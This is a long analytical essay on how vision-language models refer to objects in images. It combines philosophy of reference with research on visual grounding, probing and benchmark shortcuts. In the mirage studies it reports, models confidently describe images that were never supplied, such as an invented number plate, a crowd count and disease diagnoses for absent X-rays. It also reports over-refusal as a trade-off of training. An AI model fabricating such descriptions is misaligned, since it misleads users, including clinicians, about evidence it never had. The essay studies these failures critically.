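Gareth Evans explained reference by the source of a speaker's information rather than by causal chains between speakers. On his account of names, as Koch summarizes it, a name refers to the dominant source of the information its user associates with it. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans held that a thought about "that dog" depends on a continuing flow of information from the dog and an ability to locate it. This explains what is wrong with a description that gives "that dog" the collar of the left dog and the limp of the right one. If neither dog is the dominant source of the information, the description may not be about either.

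The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a mechanism that could keep such information together. He argued that the visual system assigns a few indexes to objects, like fingers placed on them, before it works out what the objects are. The main evidence, described by Raftopoulos and Müller (2002) in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, comes from experiments by Pylyshyn and Storm. Several identical shapes moved around a screen, and people had to keep track of the ones that had been marked at the start, which they could do only by following where each one went. Raftopoulos and Müller conclude that we can single out an object without describing it, and that this is how the word "that" first connects to things in the world.

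Some vision-language models have something comparable for still pictures. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that Qwen2-VL-7B first works out the position of the object it has to describe, then uses that position to retrieve the object's colour and shape. Swapping two objects' position signals in the relevant layers made the model give the colour of the wrong object, with 93–99% effectiveness. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) found similar stages in five models. In Qwen2-VL-7B, a state swap in layers 20 to 22 could transfer the choice of "third square" from one picture to another without transferring the square's colour, so the model gave the colour of the third square in the new picture.

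Like Pylyshyn's indexes, these signals don't depend on what the object looks like. But they represent places, whereas his indexes stay with an object when it moves. A model that tracks only places could tell the two dogs apart in a photograph but mix them up in a video once they changed sides.

This may be partly why models do so badly at the shell game, in which someone hides an object under one of several identical cups and shuffles them. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) reports that models weren't significantly better than chance even with two cups, where knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even is enough to track the object. *Ask About the Right Moment* (2026) found that open models from eight families were also near chance. It addressed this by having a separate program number and follow every cup, so that the model only had to say which number hid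 the object at the start. In a broader video test, *Benchmarking Visual State Tracking in Multimodal Video Understanding* (2026) found that even the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often lost track of one thing among lookalikes, such as a volleyball player among teammates in identical uniforms.

### Attention weights and boxes

High attention weights on the left dog's patches are some evidence that a model has singled out that dog, because Assouel and colleagues found that the components that fetch an object's features attend mainly to the patches showing that object. But other components attend elsewhere, and a high weight doesn't reveal what the model took from those patches. It might have taken "brown" and "dog" from them and the limp from somewhere else. Cui and colleagues also found information about the order of objects in the strips of background around them, and by strengthening it across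 the whole image they corrected up to 55% of the wrong answers about spatial relations in ordinary photographs. So some of the information the model uses to tell objects apart is outside the objects' own patches. Swapping the position signals gives better evidence, because it shows that the model's selection of an object controls what it says.

A bounding box is like a pointing finger. If the model draws a box around the left dog and writes "this dog is limping", anyone can see which dog the sentence is about. But the box doesn't show that the model based "limping" on the part of the image inside it.

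Models are also worse at drawing the right box than older tests suggested. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of those tests used pictures with few similar objects, or descriptions with more detail than the model needed, and that scores dropped markedly on a test without these shortcuts. In *RefBench-PRO* (2025), average performance fell by about 21% as the number of objects of the same kind increased.

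Models can also make mistakes after the object has been found. *What do MLLMs know about 'Waldo'?* (2026) describes an experiment that marked the object in the image, so models no longer had to work out which one a phrase described. This raised every model's accuracy, by 15.5 points on average, but none got beyond about 65%. Many errors must therefore have come from attaching the wrong properties to the marked object. The same problem would arise with the arrow in the dog example.

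### Does "that" require consciousness?

Campbell (2002), in *Reference and Consciousness*, argues that we know which thing someone means by "that dog" because we consciously attend to it, and that unconscious attention wouldn't give us this knowledge. In one of his examples, a companion talks about "that woman" in a crowded room, but the listener sees only a sea of faces. The listener might somehow make reliable guesses about her, but Campbell thinks the listener doesn't know which woman the companion means until she stands out in the listener's experience.

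Blindsight seems like a natural test of Campbell's view. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, but can often point to a light there or say which way it moved when an experimenter makes them guess. Campbell can say that these patients support his view, because they don't talk about "that light" of their own accord and think they are only guessing.

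However, people with blindsight lack more than experience. Their information about the blind area is sparse, and they use it only when prompted. Ned Block imagined a "super-blindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, so that correct thoughts about the blind area simply occur to him. Suppose he could follow the dog on the left as it moved, answer questions about it and correct his mistakes. It would be hard to deny that he knew which dog he was talking about. Campbell could reply that the super-blindsighter knows the dog only under a description, such as "the thing that is causing these thoughts", as a detective can think about a murderer without knowing who it is. That reply is less convincing if the super-blindsighter can also stroke the right dog.

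Attention can also work without awareness. Robert Kentridge and colleagues found that a patient, GY, responded faster to targets in his blind area when a cue had directed his attention there, though he wasn't aware of the targets. Barkasi, in *The role of experience in demonstrative thought*, accepts that experience makes visual information available for controlling attention, but argues that the information could become available in other ways. *Reference, perception, and attention* (2009) agrees with Campbell that perception fixes what "that" refers to before we apply concepts such as "dog", but denies that this requires attention to objects as such.

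If Campbell is right and models have no experience, a model never knows which dog its "that dog" refers to. The words can still refer, because the user's arrow can fix their referent and the user can see which dog it is. Koch similarly distinguishes what a name refers to from what a speaker refers to by using it, and defends only the first for language models. Uncertainty about experience therefore bears mainly on whether the model itself is talking about the dog. We can settle whether its sentence is about the left dog, and whether the information came from that dog, without knowing whether the model has experiences.

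### The pixels, the picture or the dog

People can use a picture to refer to what it shows. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Indexicals*, someone points at a map and says, "Next week, I'll be here," meaning the place that part of the map represents. People also sometimes talk about the picture itself, as in "that's blurry", and the rest of the sentence usually makes this clear. If a model says "that dog is limping", the word "limping" fits a dog and not a patch of pixels. A sceptic might object that the model has never had any contact with a dog and received only an array of numbers, so its "that" could refer at most to a patch of pixels or to the image. But the same reasoning would apply to a person looking at the photograph on a screen, which also shows them only pixels.

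Kendall Walton went further in *Transparent Pictures* (1984), arguing that we literally see things through photographs, as we do through mirrors and telescopes. A painting depends on what the painter believes is there, so a painter who looks at two dogs and hallucinates a third may paint three, while a photograph will show two whatever the photographer believes. Critics including Gregory Currie, and later Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin, objected that seeing a thing normally tells us where it is in relation to ourselves, and a photograph doesn't. Walton answered that we can see a flower through a series of mirrors with no idea where it is.

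Walton also considered a machine that turns the light from a scene directly into a written description, which is close to what a vision-language model does. He denied that we would see the scene through its text, because a reader might confuse the word "house" with "hearse", while someone looking at the scene is more likely to confuse a house with a barn. So even if he is right about photographs, a user who reads the model's answer doesn't see the dog through it.

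Reference doesn't depend on who wins this argument, because we can also talk about the people in paintings. It is enough that the picture came from the dog and that we use pictures to talk about what they show. This practice affects tests based on edited images. If someone adds a third leg to a photograph of a real ostrich, the answer "two" is still true of the ostrich that was photographed. For "two" to be wrong, the question has to be about the ostrich as the picture shows it. In a fully generated picture, like those Vo and colleagues used, there was never a real bird. "This animal" then works more like the name of a character in a novel, and the correct answer depends only on the picture.

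### When there is nothing to refer to

Suppose a user asks about an X-ray but forgets to attach it, and the model produces a mirage: "The fracture in this X-ray is displaced" (meaning the broken ends have moved out of line). The sentence isn't true, but philosophers disagree about what is wrong with it.

Bertrand Russell would have analysed "the fracture is displaced" as the claim that there is exactly one fracture and that it is displaced. If there is no fracture, the claim is false. P. F. Strawson objected that someone who says "the fracture" takes for granted, rather than asserts, that there is one. If there is none, the statement is neither true nor false. Evans took a stricter view of demonstratives. He held that if there is no X-ray for "this X-ray" to refer to, the sentence expresses no thought, although the speaker may seem to be thinking one.

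Russell's verdict of "false" is harder to reach than it looks, because he also held that "this", used as a genuine name, means nothing unless it stands for something. To reach that verdict, we have to replace "this X-ray" with a description such as "the X-ray you sent". That is a fair paraphrase of what the user will understand, but it makes negative reports ambiguous. Suppose the user sent no X-ray, and the model says "The X-ray you sent shows no fracture". This could mean that the user sent an X-ray and it shows no fracture, which is false. It could also mean that the user did not send an X-ray showing a fracture, which is true. A grader who relied on the second reading would give the model credit for a reassuring report even though there was no X-ray.

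Strawson's view is the most useful for designing a test because it puts these answers in a separate category. "No, the fracture isn't displaced" would be the wrong correction, since the user needs to hear that there was no X-ray. If the model also asserts that it received the image, that assertion is false on all three views.

Misdescribing something in an image is different from describing an image that isn't there. Keith Donnellan pointed out that a speaker can use "the man drinking a martini" to refer to a man who is actually drinking water. Similarly, if the X-ray shows a child's wrist and the model mistakes a normal growth plate for a break, "the fracture" can still refer to the growth plate, and a doctor can tell what went wrong.

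### The wrong patient's scan

Suppose a doctor means to send Ben's X-ray but attaches Anna's by mistake. Anna's wrist is broken and Ben's isn't. The model correctly reports a break, but whether the report is about Anna or Ben depends on its wording.

Suppose a doctor shows a model Anna's X-ray but mistakenly says it is Ben's. If the model replies "This X-ray shows a fracture," it is talking about the image, and the statement is true. "Ben has a fracture" is about Ben, because the model took his name from the doctor, and it is false even though every detail came from Anna's X-ray. Kripke described a similar case. Two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones and say that Jones is raking leaves. The name "Jones" refers to Jones, but in another sense they are talking about Smith.

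It is less clear whom "This patient has a fracture" is about, because the doctor wants to discuss both Ben and the person in the X-ray, and thinks they are the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry lists such conflicting intentions as a problem for theories on which the speaker's intentions fix the referent. Kaplan imagined pointing behind him without looking, at the place where a picture of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used to hang, and saying that it shows one of the greatest philosophers of the twentieth century. Someone has replaced the picture with one of the politician Spiro Agnew. Kaplan judged that he would have said something false about the picture of Agnew, whatever he had in mind. By that standard, and by Evans's emphasis on the source of the information, "this patient" is Anna. By Wettstein's standard, it is probably Ben if the doctor has been discussing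 him by name, and Anna if the conversation contains only the image.

The model may have been unable to notice the mix-up, in which case its false statement about Ben is an honest mistake. But X-rays often have the patient's name printed in a corner. If Anna's name is legible on this one, the model has evidence that the doctor sent the wrong file, and a good answer would mention the mismatch before saying anything about Ben.

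## What happens to answers when the image is removed, blurred or replaced?

Researchers have asked models the same question with no image, with an image too blurred to make out, and with a picture in which the object in question is covered or replaced. If the answer changes more than random sampling would explain, the image affected it. An unchanged answer is often not enough to show that the model wasn't using the image.

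### Questions about missing pictures

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term "mirage" for a confident description of an image that nobody supplied. To measure how often models produce mirages, the researchers wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, number plates, satellite views and circuit diagrams. Every question asks about an image, as in "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", but the researchers attached none. A response counted as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. This test is slightly broader than the definition, since a bare answer that describes nothing would also count.

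The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. For most, the rate rose to 90–100% when the researchers told them to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", a common test instruction.

The invented details are often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with textbook features. The medical descriptions leaned towards disease. Researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of missing medical image. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases together were far more common, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model fills in the most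 likely image for the question, and that images get into training data because they show something noteworthy.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, ran a similar test on 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. They combined each question with the right image, an unrelated image from the same field, an unrelated image from another field, and a black image. They counted mirages as a share of all inputs, so a model that answered everything would score 75%. The 14 models scored between 57.3% and 75%, which means that even the most cautious one answered about 76% of the questions it should have declined. This isn't quite a replication of Phantom-0, because the models always received some image, and developers have released newer models since. (The developers' own missing-image tests come up later, with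 other tests of honesty.)

Larger models may have lower mirage rates. Ahmed and colleagues gave blank and wrong images to three Qwen2.5-VL models, and the mirage rate was 45% for the model with 7 billion parameters, 39% for the one with 32 billion and 28% for the one with 72 billion.

The crudest test of causal grounding compares a model's answers with and without the image. A mirage proves that a model can describe an image it wasn't given, but not that it ignores the images it is given. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter et al., 2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The models scored 94–98% with the images and 50–57% without them, where guessing would score about 50%, so their answers depended heavily on the images. Yet when the researchers removed the image and offered "unknown" as an answer, six of the seven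 models never chose it, and the other chose it 11% of the time. Two of those six chose "unknown" for about 80% of images obscured by heavy noise, so they could use the option but didn't when there was no image.

A training experiment by Ahmed and colleagues separates the two abilities more clearly. They fine-tuned a Qwen model only on questions paired with the right image. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 49% to 56%, though part of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format. Its mirage rate on blank and wrong images rose from 45% to 96%.

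### Is a mirage a kind of hallucination?

Asadi and colleagues use "hallucination" for details that a model invents within "a valid epistemic frame", such as an extra object in a real photograph or a made-up citation in an essay. In a mirage, the frame itself is false because the model treats a non-existent image as part of the conversation and bases everything it says afterwards on it. They add that the model can still choose the right option on a test and explain it coherently, even though the image it describes doesn't exist.

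The distinction between hallucinations and mirages depends on whether the model was given an image, not on how it produced its answer. When Qwen3.8-27B described how the three-legged rhea was holding "its two legs", the description was a hallucination because the model had a picture. Without the picture, the same sentence would have been a mirage, though the model might have produced it in the same way, by filling in a typical bird. Ahmed and colleagues explain mirages as the model filling in whatever is most likely given the question, which would apply just as well to a single missing detail. Asadi and colleagues suspect that mirages involve a distinct way of operating, but acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism.

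Miah and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues count confident answers as mirages even when the model is given an image, if that image is black or is the wrong one, such as a photograph of a cat attached instead of an X-ray. *Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the term to answers about the right image when the model isn't really relying on it. Since nobody can tell this from the answer alone, the paper compares the answer with the one the model gives when the image is missing, and treats the result as a behavioural proxy. The proxy can be wrong, because a model that invents a chest X-ray with clear lungs when the image is missing will produce the same report when it carefully reads a real X-ray with clear lungs.

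It is also debatable whether the model *constructs* the false frame. In Phantom-0, the user introduces it by asking about "this chest X-ray", and the model answers as if the image were there. In the experiment on medical diagnoses, the prompt even stated that there was one attachment.

The distinction between describing a missing image and inventing a detail in a real one is still useful in practice. The two errors call for different corrections, as Strawson's view of reference implies, and for different remedies. A simple program can check whether a message has an image attached, but no equally simple check can find an invented detail.

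### High scores without images

Asadi and colleagues also gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them and called the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. Scores ranged from 60% to 99% across the benchmarks, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

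Part of any mirage score is luck. A model that answers 75% of yes-or-no questions correctly with the image would have a mirage score of 67% if it guessed at random without it. On MicroVQA, a benchmark about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of the questions correctly with the images and 43.8% without them, for a mirage score of 71%. If each question has five options, guessing would yield 20%, so the model kept 57% of its advantage over guessing when the images were removed, which is still high for a test of reading images.

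How much the images matter varies widely between benchmarks. Ahmed and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, the images raised accuracy from 57% to 60% on MicroVQA, but from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents. (GPT-5.5 often returned nothing when the image was missing, so these averages mostly reflect the other four.) Without images, the models also declined to answer more often on the kinds of test where images mattered most. They declined 43% of the document questions, citing the missing image, but almost none of the MicroVQA questions.

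Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

This model's answers lack causal grounding. Someone who heard only the answers would learn something about what the X-rays showed, but someone who already had the question would learn nothing more, because the question was all the model had. In the notation used earlier, I(A; M | Q) = 0. The result is strong evidence that anyone who has studied enough examples can work out many of the benchmark's answers from the wording of its questions. It is weaker evidence about the models this one beat, which hadn't had the same training and may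 have reached their answers in another way.

Benchmark designers often look for guessable questions by telling a model that there is no image and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this can miss some. When they gave GPT-5.1 this instruction, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did better without the instruction in 23 subjects and worse in five. They conclude that a model that proceeds as if it had an image uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when told to guess. That is possible, but the instruction might also have made the model reason less carefully, and they compared the two conditions in only one model.

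### Filtering out the guessable questions

To make existing benchmarks fairer, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Each model being compared first answers every question without the images. The researchers then discard any question that at least one model got right, and test all the models on the rest with the images restored.

With GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, the filter removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks. The models' scores fell from 62–69% to 15–23% on MicroVQA, and from 66–78% to 39–52% on MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark. On MMMU-Pro, two of the models dropped by eight or nine points and the third stayed level. The ranking of the models changed on two of the benchmarks, but the new gaps are about five and ten questions, so they could be due to chance.

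The number of discarded questions is a poor measure of how guessable a benchmark is. If three models choose at random among five options, at least one of them will be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of questions. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule with five models, and it flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions in their collection, fewer than the 70% that random guessing would have flagged. The rule is more informative for open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare. It flagged 17.5% of those.

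The lower scores are ambiguous as well. B-Clean would discard the question about the ordinary ostrich, because "two" is the obvious guess, and keep the one about the three-legged ostrich. It therefore selects questions that the models guess wrong without the image, and these are harder than average for any model that relies partly on such guesses. Discarding a question also doesn't mean that the models didn't use its image, since a model that could have guessed the number of legs may still have counted them when it had the picture.

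### Blurring the whole picture

Zhou and colleagues blurred each image in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were indistinguishable, and counted an answer as surviving only if it stayed the same at every step. This rules out most lucky matches, because a model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would match its original answer seven times in a row less than 1% of the time. They tested three small open models on twelve benchmarks, and on average 32%, 29% and 48% of the answers survived.

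On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, about half the answers survived blurring, meaning that the model gave the same answer as it had for the sharp image. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, yet 93.3% of the surviving answers were correct. Since these answers were unchanged, the 93.3% shows only that they were about as accurate as the others before blurring. It does not measure how well the model can answer from a blurred image.

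A model that examines every sharp image carefully before answering could produce much the same numbers. Suppose it answers "no" whenever it can't make anything out, and half of the correct answers are "no". About half of its answers would then stay the same when the images were blurred, and those would be as accurate as its "no" answers were for sharp images. Its overall accuracy would fall to about 50%.

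In one clearer case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was asked what some cows were eating and answered "hay" at every level of blur, although the correct answer according to the benchmark was grain. Its explanation described the picture at first, but referred to what cows usually eat as the blur increased.

Blur mainly tests whether fine detail caused an answer, because it leaves colour and layout largely intact. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged answer can be justified if enough evidence remains, but the strongest blur seems to have left little useful evidence. Across all the questions, the three models repeated their original answer for 47%, 43% and 54% of the most blurred images, and for 44%, 45% and 47% of the questions when given no image.

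The study also shows why robustness to blur can be a misleading sign of better vision. The strongest blur lowered LLaVA-1.6's accuracy by only 12 points, compared with 23 and 28 for the two Qwen models. But LLaVA was less accurate on sharp images, and blurring changed fewer of its answers, so it may have been using less of the picture.

### Removing the object in question

Lan and colleagues altered only the part of the picture that the question asked about. They took POPE questions whose correct answer was "yes", such as whether there is a baseball glove in the picture, and used automatic tools to find the object and remove it in different ways.

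| What the researchers did to the object | How often models still answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 93–99% |
| Blacked out its exact shape | 67–94% |
| Blacked out a box around it | 44–84% |
| Replaced it with something else | 27–63% |

Blacking out an object is a weaker test than it appears, because the image can still contain evidence of the object. A black patch in the shape of a glove, at the end of a baseball player's arm, is good evidence of a glove. A model that answers "yes" when asked if there is a glove may be making a sensible inference from the image without the glove's own pixels. Blacking out a box around the glove also hides its outline, but the player and the field remain.

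Replacing the object gives the strongest evidence because, as with an edited pair, it changes the correct answer to "no" (provided the picture contains no second glove). The right answer for a hidden object is less clear, and might be "I can't tell". The largest of three Qwen3-VL models did worse than the smallest, wrongly answering "yes" for 35% of the replaced objects compared with 27%.

Lan and colleagues also measured the margin log p("yes") − log p("no"). It fell after every kind of change but often stayed above zero, so the object had influenced the models even in many cases where the answer stayed the same. The margins were also still well above those for questions with no image, so something else in the picture was making "yes" more likely, presumably the kind of scene in which people wear baseball gloves. Such an answer is causally grounded in the scene but not sufficiently in the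 object.

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, turned this approach into a score for individual questions. A program finds the region that the question is about and blurs it. If p(w) is the probability of token w as the next token with the original image, and p′(w) is its probability with the blurred one, the score is

Σ_w p(w) log [ p(w) / p′(w) ],

which is the KL divergence that appeared in the analysis of training. Zhang calls a model insensitive on a question if the score is below 0.05. Across six open models and three benchmarks, between 40% and 97% of the questions met that condition.

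A score near 0.05 can reflect a large effect. In the earlier worked example, the ostrich's extra leg cut the odds of "two" against "three" by a factor of nearly nine, but the score for that change is only about 0.056, just above Zhang's threshold. The formula weights each token by its original probability, so the score changes little when an unlikely answer becomes several times more likely.

Zhang also found that probes using the models' own encoders could distinguish blurred images from sharp ones with 72–79% accuracy on the insensitive questions, while the most probable token changed for only 2–11% of these questions. Zhang interprets this as a failure to pass visual information on to the answer. But the probes detect the blurring, and a model that still recognizes a blurred spoon should keep answering that the picture contains a spoon. To show that information had been lost, the probes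 would have to detect something that should have changed the answer.

The score has other limits, several of which Zhang points out. The program often can't find the right region in charts and diagrams. A low score also isn't a reliable sign of error. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the 20% of questions with the lowest scores had an error rate of 10.5%, and the 20% with the highest scores had no errors. On a benchmark of basic visual features, the pattern reversed, with error rates of 15% for the lowest scores and 25% for the highest. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the model's confidence in its answer predicted errors better than any measure that included the score.

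The models do respond to images in general. In a test of 200 questions with Qwen3-VL-8B, blurring the relevant region left 41.5% of the scores below the threshold, but blurring the whole image left only 6% below it. Different models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions, with an average rank correlation of 0.40. This suggests that some questions require little information from the region, perhaps because the rest of the picture is enough to answer them.

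### Teaching models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to eliminate the mirages through training. They paired each of 3,000 questions with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different field. The model learned to answer when given the right image, and otherwise to say that the image was blank or didn't show what the question asked about. In a separate earlier stage, they trained the connector to match questions with their images.

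They applied the method in 15 training runs on ten open models. Mirages on blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Both figures are probably too high, because human checks showed that the automatic judge overcounted mirages. The results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, show where the method worked and what it cost:

| Input | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Black image: mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
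| Wrong image from another field: mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind: mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Right image: model declines to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

A model can recognize a black image without reading the question, but to reject a wrong chest X-ray, it has to check whether the X-ray shows what the question asks about. Most of the remaining mirages came from images like these. The false refusal rate in the last row ranged from 3.5% to 25% between runs, and runs with fewer mirages tended to have more false refusals. In one run on InternVL3-8B, only 2.9% of the bad inputs produced mirages, but the model declined 44% of the questions that had the right image, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 53% to 36%.

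What the model learns depends closely on its training examples. When the researchers added only black images to the usual training data, mirages on black images disappeared, but the model still produced mirages for 92% of the wrong images. When they instead trained it to refuse unanswerable questions about the right image, the overall mirage rate was still 77%. The model evidently needed training on mismatched images, though randomly chosen ones worked about as well as carefully selected ones.

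A separate program can instead compare the question with the image before the model answers. Miah and colleagues built one that let through about 10% of the unsuitable images. Ahmed and colleagues found that the best such filters could match their method on mirages for one Qwen model, but left it with fewer correct answers about the right images (38–40%, compared with 45%). Unlike training, a filter can only discard answers, not improve them.

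Training a model to decline questions doesn't necessarily improve its use of visual details. When Ahmed and colleagues blurred images that matched the questions, their trained model's rate of declining rose from 29% to 63%, so it did respond to the loss of evidence. But on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the picture, it scored 56.7%, compared with 56.2% for the original model. It had become better at judging whether an image suits a question, which is closer to a test of reference than of causal grounding, but apparently no better at using the details of a suitable image.

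Even a model trained perfectly in this way would miss some mismatches, such as Anna's unlabelled X-ray attached to a question about Ben's wrist, because the image does show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues' data contain hardly any such cases. They checked the 3,000 wrong images of the same kind that they used in training, and only two plausibly showed what the question asked about.

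## Can a model register a visual detail without using or reporting it?

When a model answers "two" for both ostriches, the encoder may have lost the information about the third leg, or that information may have reached the later layers without affecting the answer. We can't tell which from the answer, because it is the same in both cases. The model's explanation may not help either, since a model can use a detail without mentioning it or mention one that played no part in its answer.

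### Following the leg through a small model

Zhou and colleagues looked for the lost detail inside Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 36 layers in its language model. They used 197 edited pairs from Vo and colleagues' benchmark, in which the right answer is always a number from one to nine. The model counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary pictures but in only 6 of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer for the edited picture as for the ordinary one. Rewording the question as "Count the legs of this animal" made little difference. The model then counted correctly in 132 ordinary pictures and gave the same answer for the edited version in 120 of those cases.

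To test whether the model's internal state contained the true count, the researchers trained a probe on each layer's state at the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins. The 19,753 training photographs, all of which the model had counted correctly, came from a separate collection, so the probes could not memorize the edited pictures. The researchers considered only layers where the probe was over 90% accurate on new photographs. In 49.8% of the edited pictures for which the model had given the usual number, a probe in the middle layers gave the true count a probability above 50% before the usual number overtook it for the remaining layers. For the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the figure was 62.5%.

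In roughly half of the failures, the true count seems to have reached the position where the answer begins, which the wrong answers alone could not have shown. This estimate may be too high, because the count had to pass the threshold at only one layer, and the probes' readings were sometimes inconsistent between layers. It would help to know how often the same probes give "three" for the ordinary ostrich.

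A count that a probe can read might still have no connection with the answer. For each pair and each layer, Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how far the edit moved the probe and how far it moved the model's output:

u = s(edited) − s(ordinary)

M = t(edited) − t(ordinary)

Here s is the probe's logit for the new count minus its logit for the usual one, and t is the same margin in the model's output, so M is the Δ defined earlier. Taking the difference removes the model's general bias toward "two". If the model's answer draws on the information the probe detects, pairs with a large u should also have a large M. The researchers fitted a line to the pairs. Its slope is the change in M, in logits, per standard deviation of u. The slope was 0.123 for layers 12–23 and 0.876 for layers 24–35.

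The high slope in the late layers is partly expected. The state after the last layer fully determines the logits, so a good probe there measures nearly the same thing as the output. The low slope in the middle layers is more informative, because it means the edits that moved those probes most were generally not the ones that moved the answer most.

A slope shows only a correlation, so the researchers tested for a causal effect by swapping states. They ran the model on the ordinary picture, replaced the last position's state after a chosen layer with the state from the edited picture, and let the remaining layers run. Swapping just before layer 27 shifted the output towards the new count by an average of 0.067 logits, compared with 0.223 just after layer 27 and 0.301 after the last layer. Swaps at points within layer 27 showed that nearly all of the increase across that layer came from its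 attention step.

A swap after the final layer gives the model exactly the logits it had for the edited picture, so the last of these figures, 0.301, is the whole average effect of the edit. It multiplies the odds of the new count against the usual one by e^0.301 ≈ 1.35. This model uses the edited detail, but so weakly that it hardly ever changes the answer. About three quarters of the effect is present by the end of layer 27.

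### Information at the image positions

In the middle-layer swaps, Zhou and colleagues replaced the state only at the last position, so the image tokens still came from the ordinary picture. When attention in layer 27 read from those tokens, they still represented an ostrich with two legs, whatever the researchers had inserted. The count that the probes had read at the last position therefore had little influence, but the middle layers may have held the same information elsewhere, where it did matter.

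In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with up to 72 billion parameters on pictures of familiar things in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. In nine of the models, they replaced internal states partway through the run on the blue banana with states from a run on a yellow one. Replacing the states at only the last position changed 0–1% of answers from the visible colour to the usual one, while replacing them at every position changed 60–84%. In seven of the nine models, replacing only the states at the image positions had almost the same effect as replacing all of them. The information that decides the answer is therefore still mostly at the image positions before the late layers.

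Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tested whether the models had registered the colour less clearly in the cases they got wrong, and apparently they hadn't. The distance between a model's states for the blue and yellow bananas was about the same whether it favoured the visible colour or the usual one, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Probes for the colour were also about equally confident in both groups. The researchers conclude that the models see well but fail to act on what they see.

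That conclusion is well supported for colour but may not extend to counting. Colour is easy for these models, which favoured the visible colour in 58–96% of the pictures. Giving the model more image tokens for the legs of the three-legged rhea discussed at the start corrected its answer, so much of that error arose before the visual information reached the language model. The paper also reports that, across seven models, the size of the final margin between the two colours predicted how often a model followed the image, with a rank correlation of 0.847. This finding is weaker than it looks because the paper counts a model as following the image when that same margin is positive, which almost guarantees a strong correlation.

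### Could the model have used what the probe found?

A complex probe may extract information that the rest of the model can't, and Zhou and colleagues' probes were small neural networks. If that happened here, it would be misleading to say the model ignored the leg, because the rest of the model couldn't read the information the probes found.

Their fine-tuning experiment raised accuracy from 12% to 65% by training on edited pairs, and it changed only the language model. The encoder must therefore have already been passing on enough detail, unless the model memorized the pictures. Memorization is a real possibility, because the training set consisted of slightly altered copies of pictures from the same benchmark. The researchers also put the retrained layers into the original model, a few at a time, starting from the end. Accuracy rose most as they went from replacing the last 14 layers to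 replacing the last 20, while replacing only the middle layers raised it to just 24%. Learning to use the detail apparently required changes across the second half of the network, not just at the end.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried to correct three models without training them. They computed the average difference between a model's states for altered and ordinary pictures, then added it to the states at an early layer while the model processed new pictures. Accuracy on colours rose by 1.4 to 3.4 points from 84–88%, and a more selective version raised it by up to 3.8 points. The models evidently had some of the information they needed to answer correctly, but most of the errors remained.

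### Attention in the right place

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, examined where models attend when they answer wrongly. They used questions for which people had marked the image region containing the evidence. In the models' deeper layers, the marked regions received much more attention than the rest of the image, even when the answer was wrong.

Models answered more accurately, on average, when the researchers made the region containing the evidence stand out. The researchers used a small set of examples to select the layers whose attention best matched the marked evidence. For each new question, they darkened the parts of the image that those layers attended to least, then asked the question again. The questions were mostly about printed text in documents, receipts and photographs. Averaged over eight models, the share of answers that exactly matched the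 correct one rose by 5.67 points. Simply telling the models to look at the evidence changed the score by less than a point in either direction.

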